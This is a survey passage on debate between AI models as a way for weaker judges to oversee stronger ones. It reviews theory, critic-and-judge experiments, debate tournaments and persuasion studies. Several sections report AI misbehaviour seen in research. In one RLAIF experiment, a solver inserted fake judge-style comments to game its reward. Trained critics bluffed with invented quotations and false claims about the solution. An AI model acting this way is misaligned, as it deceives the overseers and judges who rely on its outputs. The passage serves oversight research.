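A win rate measures how often a debater persuades a particular judge against particular opponents. If two debaters face the same opponents and judge and argue each side equally often, the one that wins more is probably better at winning under those conditions. It may win more because it is better at finding flaws, or because it writes more clearly, uses more jargon or benefits from speaking last.

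To test whether con wins by finding and exploiting a logical flaw, researchers could vary pro's case. In one version, pro would cite sales figures only from cities that banned cars. In the other, pro would repair the flaw by also showing that sales stayed flat in similar cities without a ban. If con is exploiting the flaw, it should win more often against the first version, and the judge should give the missing comparison as the reason. If con wins equally often against both, its success comes from something else.

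A low win rate is equally hard to interpret. In the debate at the start of this section, con found the flaw in the sales argument and pro had no answer, but con still lost because of the clean air argument.

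## Whether attacks find real errors when the answer is known

When a debate question has a known answer, researchers can check whether the critic was right and whether the criticism made the judge more accurate. They can't check a judge's verdict on a question like whether a city should ban cars, because there is no answer to look up.

Suppose a model writes a short program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 as its best candidate and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This works for most lists, but it returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −5. A second model, the critic, reviews the program, and a judge decides whether the program is correct. The review can fail in three ways.

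- **Missed error:** The critic approves the program.
- **False alarm:** The critic claims that the program fails when a number appears twice, which is untrue.
- **Ignored criticism:** The critic points out what happens with −3 and −5, but the judge passes the program anyway.

Most known-answer experiments record whether the judge's verdict was right, but not whether the critic's reason was, so they can miss false criticisms. If the judge believes the false alarm about repeated numbers and rejects the faulty program, the experiment counts this as a success.

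### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A clear example involves counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000. There are actually 168, but the judge has no time to count them. Bob challenges the claim, so Alice has to say how many of the primes are below 500 and how many are above. Her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half again. After about ten rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

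Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in Go when the number of turns is limited. They treat the proof as an analogy for debates with human judges, and they say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting.

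In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always find the wrong figure because he can count the primes himself. This matters because, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal lets the judge take a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other side's position.

### Errors that neither side can find

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false because he has worked out the answer another way. But if he has to point to the wrong step, he can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If he guesses wrong, the judge sees him attack a sound step and fail.

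This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a way for a dishonest debater to win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the error.

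1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one the judge can check.

Bob can now give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. Neither side knows which step is wrong, so Alice can't reliably pick out a bad estimate. But the conclusion needs every step to be true, so a 1% doubt about each is enough to reject it. Bob wins if neither side can find a flaw in the other's position.

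Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computation than the prover uses. But the estimator can raise the same doubts about a correct argument with 100 steps. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer could supply so many overlapping tests that the program is probably right even if the estimator doubts each one. A prover that can find only unstable arguments for a true claim will lose.

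Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof. The theorem is about idealised players, so it doesn't show that language models would play this well.

### One critique does most of the work

Early experiments with real debaters gave mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites research in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In many of these experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting it, without refuting anything.

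*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, removes this advantage by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the two then exchange speeches. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper mainly compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming a grid.

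*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the same programming and logic experiments and adds three on maths. The programming and logic scores match those from May, so the post extends the May results but doesn't independently confirm them. The table shows how well the judge labelled solutions as right or wrong, measured by macro F1, where 1 is perfect.

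| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
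| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate, because full debate did better than a one-sided defence in those rows. But on maths, hearing the defence made every judge worse. Adding a critique to the solution clearly helped judges in four rows and made little difference in the other four.

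Adding rebuttals to the critique did not help. On the three programming and logic pairings where debate worked, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This doesn't fit the original theory well, since the outcome of the prime-counting debate depends entirely on the later rounds. One possible reason is that a single counterexample often settles whether a program works. If the critic gives the list −3 and −5, for example, the proposer has no good reply for the judge to consider.

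On those three pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. The rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and judges did not reject noticeably more correct solutions. When the critics were mistaken, they had mostly approved a wrong solution rather than invented an objection, possibly because they were free to agree. A commenter on the forum post objected that this freedom made the method closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that it was not adversarial.

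### Does the judge check the critic?

According to the May paper, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. Neither condition held in the two programming pairings where debate failed. A review of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts found that it had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

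The forum post also reports how often judges were right depending on whether the critic was right.

| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

When the critic was correct, the judges still disagreed with it in about 10% to 22% of cases, including both criticisms they ignored and correct approvals they rejected. When the critic was wrong, the judges were also wrong about half the time. The judges' lower accuracy in these cases is partly expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems.

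Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. This is hard to reconcile with the May paper's review, which found that the larger Qwen judge had checked the solution in 98% of cases. But that review covered correct verdicts, so the judge may have been less careful when it was wrong.

A judge's verdicts will improve if it mostly copies a better-informed critic, but copying gives it little protection against a critic that is trying to mislead it.

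### Training a critic to win

Unlike the May experiments, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) rewarded critics for winning. The paper studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model earns rewards for answers that another model approves. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to earn approval without getting better at the task.

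Researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic commented on the solution before the vote and earned the remaining share. The same model played both roles and learned from both. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

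Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, this behaviour did not develop, and the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the answer key. The gain of about two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not collapsing after the peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

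### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which is legitimate criticism. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it earned more by attacking them.

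Kenton and colleagues also had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They add that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

False alarms became much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, adding bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

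This judge's verdicts stayed more accurate during training when the solver could rebut the critic, and the solver also ended up more accurate. With the normal judge, rebuttals made no difference, as in the May experiments. This is probably because rebuttals are most useful when the critic raises false alarms that the judge can't detect alone. But the solver's rebuttals also became aggressive, so their logic may not fully explain the benefit.

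The solver's improvement doesn't prove that the criticisms were true. In another test, the researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon ignored the instruction, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them. The solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as when neither model had been told to mislead. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate training works.

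### Why proving the truth is harder to learn

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better if it were rewarded for being right. They trained it in two ways on a fixed set of solutions.

- **Judging:** The critic earned a reward for correctly labelling a solution as right or wrong.
- **Convincing:** The critic earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument.

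The critic learned to label solutions accurately, so it could tell which ones were wrong, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn which arguments worked.

Convincing the judge of the truth is also harder than winning an ordinary debate. An ordinary critic only has to argue that the solution is wrong, and a trick that fools the judge once, such as a made-up quotation, can work on thousands of problems. A critic that defends the truth has to work out why each solution is right or wrong, then explain this to a judge that may not be able to follow.

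The experiment's rules made this even harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a bad step can still end with the right number. Even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge would have to solve the problem itself to be sure of the verdict.

Other training methods reward critics for correct answers. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several models answer a question, and a critic reads their answers before giving its own. The main part of the critic's reward is twice the difference between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the other models that were right. A correct critic therefore earns more when fewer of the others are right, getting 1.5 if a quarter of them were right and 0.5 if three quarters were. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to choose between conflicting answers. Neither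 reward depends on persuading a judge, which removes the incentive to bluff. But a critic in *MADA-RL* earns the same reward whether it finds the error in the others' reasoning or ignores their reasoning and solves the problem from scratch.

### Human judges and AI judges

The experiments with code and maths used only AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares AI judges with human ones. The questions concern ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

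The researchers selected people so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where people questioned one model arguing for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

People's accuracy improved significantly after debate, in the statistical sense, but was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six. Debate may therefore have mainly undone people's initial mistakes.

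AI judges that had not been given a belief usually started much higher, probably because they had met the facts in training.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little misleading, because GPT-5.2 clearly improved and every AI judge except Gemma was still far more accurate than people after the debate. People had more to learn, and the researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Gemma's result is the most worrying, because the model gave up many correct answers after reading arguments for false ones.

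The researchers also prompted some AI judges to start with a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, so the arguments for the truth rarely persuaded it. But the researchers had told it to answer from the assigned point of view, and to revise that view if the debate gave it strong reasons. It may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise a good argument.

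Letting judges talk to each other did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in choosing the true statement abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was alone in choosing the false one switched to the truth 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. For human judges, the best method was to vote without discussion and give confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

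### Resolving disagreements instead

If winning gives debaters a reason to mislead, having them settle the question together might work better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or step, and then decide whether to keep their answer or adopt the other's. They had up to five turns. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer throughout.

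The researchers tested the methods on 620 hard multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Both judges were much weaker models.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Judges did badly with debate in this setting, where picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right 50% of the time. They did better when the models argued separately without answering each other. Five turns of attacks on each other's arguments seem to have made it harder for a weak judge to see which debater was right.

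The result for resolving disagreements is less impressive than it looks. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so this judge contributed almost nothing. Always choosing the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6%, although nobody could be sure in advance which model was stronger.

The models may also have learned little from examining the crux. By the paper's counts, GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer 87% of the time when it was wrong, but also 86% of the time when it was right. Kimi K2 was more discerning, switching 48% of the time when it was wrong and 27% when it was right. When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge has no opposing argument to consider.

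The method's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With one pair of models, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but about 3 points lower with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and say that debate is just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate at least gives an honest model the task of exposing a dishonest one. In a search for agreement, a dishonest model could keep its position until the other gave in.

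### Correcting each other's answers

Models can also argue among themselves without a judge. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested this with puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies can do either. The models read a set of statements from each player and had to work out everyone's role.

In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth. If a model decides that Olivia is a knight, who always tells the truth, another model can prove it wrong. Violet and Rachel must either both be telling the truth or both be lying, so Olivia's claim is false.

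Three models first solved each puzzle alone. They then discussed one player at a time, revised their answers and voted. The share of puzzles that the team solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. A supervising model such as GPT-5 broke ties, but tie-breaking can't explain the whole improvement because the individual models also improved. Some of the improvement may have come from working through the puzzle again one player at a time, rather than from other models' arguments. None of the six controlled experiments tested this by having a model rework the puzzle alone.

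The models often followed the majority. A model in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. In a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one team. Such corrections were rare, but of all the changes the researchers tracked, they were the most strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

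*Beyond Answer Sharing*, from October 2026, introduces a method, TrueMAD, to encourage corrections of this kind. Four copies of a model each answer a question and see each other's answers. Before revising its own answer, each copy writes separate advice to each of the others about the recipient's reasoning. The advice can support the reasoning, point out an error or ask a question.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen3 30B on competition maths, graduate-level science, and questions about common misconceptions. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by rebuttal precision, a score from 1 to 10 for locating and explaining an exact error.

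| Method | Maths | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing answers | 29.8%, 3.16 | 54.1%, 3.86 | 77.9%, 3.84 |
| Sharing answers, with a prompt to evaluate them | 30.4%, 3.41 | 55.3%, 4.53 | 78.0%, 4.99 |
| TrueMAD | 35.4%, 3.82 | 58.0%, 4.86 | 79.3%, 5.42 |

TrueMAD did best on both measures. On maths, models using it were about twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, while models that only shared answers were slightly more likely to abandon a right one. Part of the accuracy gain came from the extra steps TrueMAD uses, since models that spent the same number of steps criticising their own answers reached 33.3% on maths. Self-criticism gave little or no benefit on the other two sets.

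A higher precision score did not always mean more accurate answers. On the misconception questions, prompting models to evaluate other answers raised the score by more than a point but barely changed accuracy. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the models' conclusions, so it is unclear how many of the errors the models pointed out were real.

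## Contests between models and against human debaters

In a full debate, a debater has to find flaws in the opponent's arguments, defend its own case and persuade the judge, so a win alone doesn't show that the winner's attacks were sound. Scoring how well each side answered the other would give better evidence, but researchers have rarely done this.

### Preparing answers before the opponent speaks

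IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe how it prepared its rebuttals.

1. **Predict.** Before the debate, the program lists claims the opponent might make. It takes them from a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles, from a library of general arguments that people wrote or edited, and, for a few topics, from a debating website.
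2. **Listen.** Speech recognition turns the opponent's speech into text, and other components check which of the predicted claims the opponent made.
3. **Answer.** If the claim came from the library or the website, the program uses the answer stored with it. If the claim came from the newspapers, the program looks for a sentence of evidence that mentions similar concepts and seems to oppose the opponent's side.

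The library works because the same arguments recur across motions. Debaters often argue that a ban would create a black market, for example. If con says a car ban would create a black market in permits, the program may recognise the general claim and give the stored reply. It also has stock replies to loaded words such as "harmful".

This method can't answer a claim that is missing from the list. Even when the claim is there, the reply may not address it. Suppose con says that sales rose just as fast in cities that still allowed cars. Project Debater might reply with a newspaper sentence about rising sales in a city that banned cars. That sentence mentions the right concepts and supports the right side, but con has already accepted that sales rose there.

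Slonim and colleagues tested Project Debater on 78 motions. Raters read its opening speech, a human expert's opposing speech, and its second speech, then rated how far they agreed that the first speaker had performed decently. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the motions. As a check, the researchers sometimes replaced the second speech with one that Project Debater had written for a different motion, and those debates scored lower.

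Raters noticed when a speech was on the wrong topic, but the check didn't test whether they would notice a speech on the right topic that failed to answer the human's arguments. Rebuttals made up only 11.3% of the words in Project Debater's speeches, and the claims they answered made up another 2.4%, so a debate could score well with very little rebuttal. A stricter check would have kept the same motion but replaced the rebuttal with one answering another person's speech.

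In February 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former grand finalist at the world debating championships. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Because 79% of the audience already supported subsidies and 13% opposed them, Project Debater could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. Nature Asia reported that Natarajan won, but the uneven starting vote makes the result poor evidence of whose rebuttals were better.

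### Four models working as a team

A language model can read the opponent's speech and write a reply to it, so it doesn't need a list of predicted claims. Agent4Debate, a system Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, divides this work among four copies of a model, each with different instructions.

- **The searcher** breaks the motion into smaller questions, looks them up on the web and organises the results. In the later stages, it searches only when the writer asks for something specific.
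- **The analyser** plans each speech. For a rebuttal, it identifies where the two sides differ, including how they define the terms of the motion and what standard they want the judge to use, and suggests ways to attack.
- **The writer** turns the plan into a speech.
- **The reviewer** criticises the draft and sends it back until it is good enough. For a rebuttal, it checks that the attacks are appropriate and don't contradict the team's own case.

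The pro side needed the reviewer's last check in the car-ban debate, where it promised shoppers nearly empty streets and then promised permits to most drivers.

Zhang and colleagues collected 200 debates on their 66 motions. The participants were Agent4Debate running on seven models, two simpler systems with web search, and ten people. The people had two to four years of debate-team training and got two days to prepare for each motion.

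Each debate received up to three points from the human judges and, separately, up to three from Debatrix, the note-taking LLM judge, which ran on GPT-4o mini. The researchers converted the results into two sets of Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. It gives each participant an ability γ and assumes that A beats B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = e^γᴬ / (e^γᴬ + e^γᴮ)

The ratings are the ability estimates that best fit the results. Zhang and colleagues gave clear wins more weight, with 0.95 for a 3–0 result and 0.73 for a 2–1 result. The ten people share one rating.

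| Debater | Human judges | Debatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Debate, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,041 | 1,034 |
| Agent4Debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,031 | 1,033 |
| Agent4Debate, GPT-4o | 1,029 | 1,022 |
| People | 1,006 | 978 |
| Agent4Debate, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,000 | 1,012 |
| Agent4Debate, Qwen2 72B | 1,000 | 1,023 |
| Simpler system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 991 | 982 |
| Agent4Debate, GLM-4-Air | 972 | 1,012 |
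| Agent4Debate, DeepSeek-Chat | 972 | 1,004 |
| Simpler system, DeepSeek-Chat | 963 | 954 |

The human judges ranked the human debaters fourth out of ten, and Debatrix ranked them ninth. In the 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate, the human judges gave Agent4Debate an average of 1.78 points out of 3 and the people 1.22, while Debatrix gave Agent4Debate 2.58. The gap in the human judges' scores could easily be chance over 30 debates, so Zhang and colleagues' phrase "comparable to humans" is a fair description of the human judges' verdicts. The humans in this comparison were fairly experienced debaters, not champions.

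The gap between the two kinds of judge probably has little to do with rebuttal. Debatrix scores sources and language, which puts people at a disadvantage. They rarely cite sources aloud, and speech recognition transcribed their speeches, preserving their hesitations and adding errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the human judges cared more about logic and debating skill, but those judges voted only for a winner, so their votes can't confirm this.

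The researchers also had the full system debate versions of itself that each lacked one agent, and Debatrix judged the debates. The scores in each pair add up to 3.

| Missing agent | Overall, full system against reduced system | Argument only |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2.12 to 0.88 | 2.01 to 0.99 |
| Analyser | 1.76 to 1.24 | 1.79 to 1.21 |
| Reviewer | 1.93 to 1.07 | 2.13 to 0.87 |

The analyser, which works out what the opponent has argued, made the least difference, and the searcher made the most overall. This suggests Agent4Debate won mainly by bringing better evidence. However, each comparison used only 20 debates on five motions, too few to rank the agents confidently. Agent4Debate has since become a standard opponent for newer systems, and TreeDebater and R-Debater, the system from Li and colleagues, both outperformed it overall.

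### Ranking models against each other

Contests without people are cheaper to run, so researchers can use them to rank many models. Researchers sometimes mention rebuttal in their instructions to the judge. Moniri and colleagues, for example, told their LLM judge to consider seven criteria, including counterarguments and logical consistency. But the judge combined these into one score from 1 to 10 for each side, so the scores don't show how good the rebuttals were.

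Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) announced FlagEval Debate, a contest run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in English, Chinese, Korean and Arabic. On older ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, two models answer the same user without seeing each other's replies. BAAI wanted models to respond to each other, and reported that a few hundred debates were enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. Debating experts judged the models' reasoning, depth of argument and language, while the public voted for the side they preferred.

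The thirteen models entered included OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Early on, one model wrote speeches for both sides at once, and others agreed with their opponents instead of arguing back. BAAI reduced these errors by rewriting the prompts and changing the input format.

FlagEval Debate provides little evidence about rebuttal. BAAI kept the models anonymous in its published results and held back its detailed findings on reasoning and rhetoric until more experts had judged the debates. The companies behind five of the models tuned their own entries, while BAAI set up the other eight, so a win could also reflect the effort put into the prompt. Models with different styles would also quickly get different results, even if they were equally good at finding flaws.

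### Turning exam questions into debates

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, rank models using debates about questions with known answers. They aimed to detect models that do well on a test because its questions and answers were in their training data.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 20. The official answer is eight. The pro model is given this answer to defend. The con model is told that eight is wrong and has to propose and defend another answer. It might argue for nine by counting 1 as a prime, and pro could refute this by pointing out that 1 doesn't meet the definition. The judge sees the question and the debate but not the official answer. After at least two rounds, the judge can pick a winner or ask for another round. If the judge hasn't picked a winner after five rounds, pro wins.

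Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Every model faced every other in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates, and each model took part in 1,000 of them. GPT-4o judged the debates.

| Model | Test accuracy | Debates won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
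| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The two rankings are similar. Cao and Zhao think Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks higher in the debates than on the test because it argues better. That is plausible, but each test question is worth two percentage points, so small differences in test scores may be due to chance.

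The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the untrained version. Against DeepSeek V3, its win rate fell from 17% to 16%. That rate rose from 22% to 26% when it had to defend the official answer and fell from 12% to 6% when it had to argue against it.

Training on the answers clearly didn't make Llama a better debater. The evidence that it made Llama worse is weak, because 46 wins out of 100 could be chance and the fall from 12% to 6% is a difference of three debates. Cao and Zhao conclude that the model memorised answers without understanding them. They are probably right, but the format would hide the benefit of memorisation, because the pro side is already given the correct answer and the con side has to argue against it even if it has memorised it.

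Because the official answers are known, a win for pro usually means that it persuaded the judge to reject a wrong answer, which is close to refuting a real error. However, pro also wins if the judge never decides. A win for con usually means that the judge accepted a wrong answer.

The con side, which argued against the official answer, often won. Even when defending the correct answer, Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3. Cao and Zhao rightly present this as a sign that the method distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it also means that DeepSeek persuaded the judge to reject the official answer about 90% of the time. DeepSeek may have found real flaws, since a weak model can give bad reasons for a right answer, or it may have bluffed, and the win counts don't show which.

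Agreement between judges does not settle this either. In a smaller tournament with four debaters, six of seven judges produced the same ranking, but all six could have rewarded the same persuasive mistakes. The seventh, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the software awarded its debates to pro by default. Cao and Zhao acknowledge that judges may favour persuasiveness over correctness, but expect this to matter less on harder questions, where they think rhetoric without substance stops working. Judges may also find errors harder to spot on such questions, which would make this bias matter more.

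### Llama against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to assessing the parts of a debate separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picking a winner and scoring both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

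Llama won 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with winning 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. It ranked sixth of 21 on average score, but this ranking is less certain than the win rate because each person would have had only five debates if the debates were split evenly.

The scores on the separate dimensions are more informative. Llama generally beat experienced debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and roughly matched them on most dimensions of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Matching them on substance makes it a good debater, but the convincingness and evidence scores don't measure rebuttal or logic, since a speech can be convincing and full of evidence without addressing the other side's argument.

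Raters' own views also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether Llama or a person had argued it. The better debater may have changed the raters' minds, or the raters may have picked whichever side they agreed with.

Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and was far behind the best models by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the result is best read as a minimum for what models can now do.

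### Out-persuading champions

Newer models have beaten stronger human opponents at persuasion, though not in a debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to persuade by providing information.

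The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems shifted it by another 4.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the statistical analysis, and no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

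Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Separately, they made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

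| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Shift in opinion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. The coaching had no clear effect on how persuasive they were, so the tie came mostly from slowing the AI down.

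The restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. They also rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale.

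The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims matters in itself, because longer messages also leave more room to explain a point or answer an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that more claims might persuade because each one adds a little, because one of them suits the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

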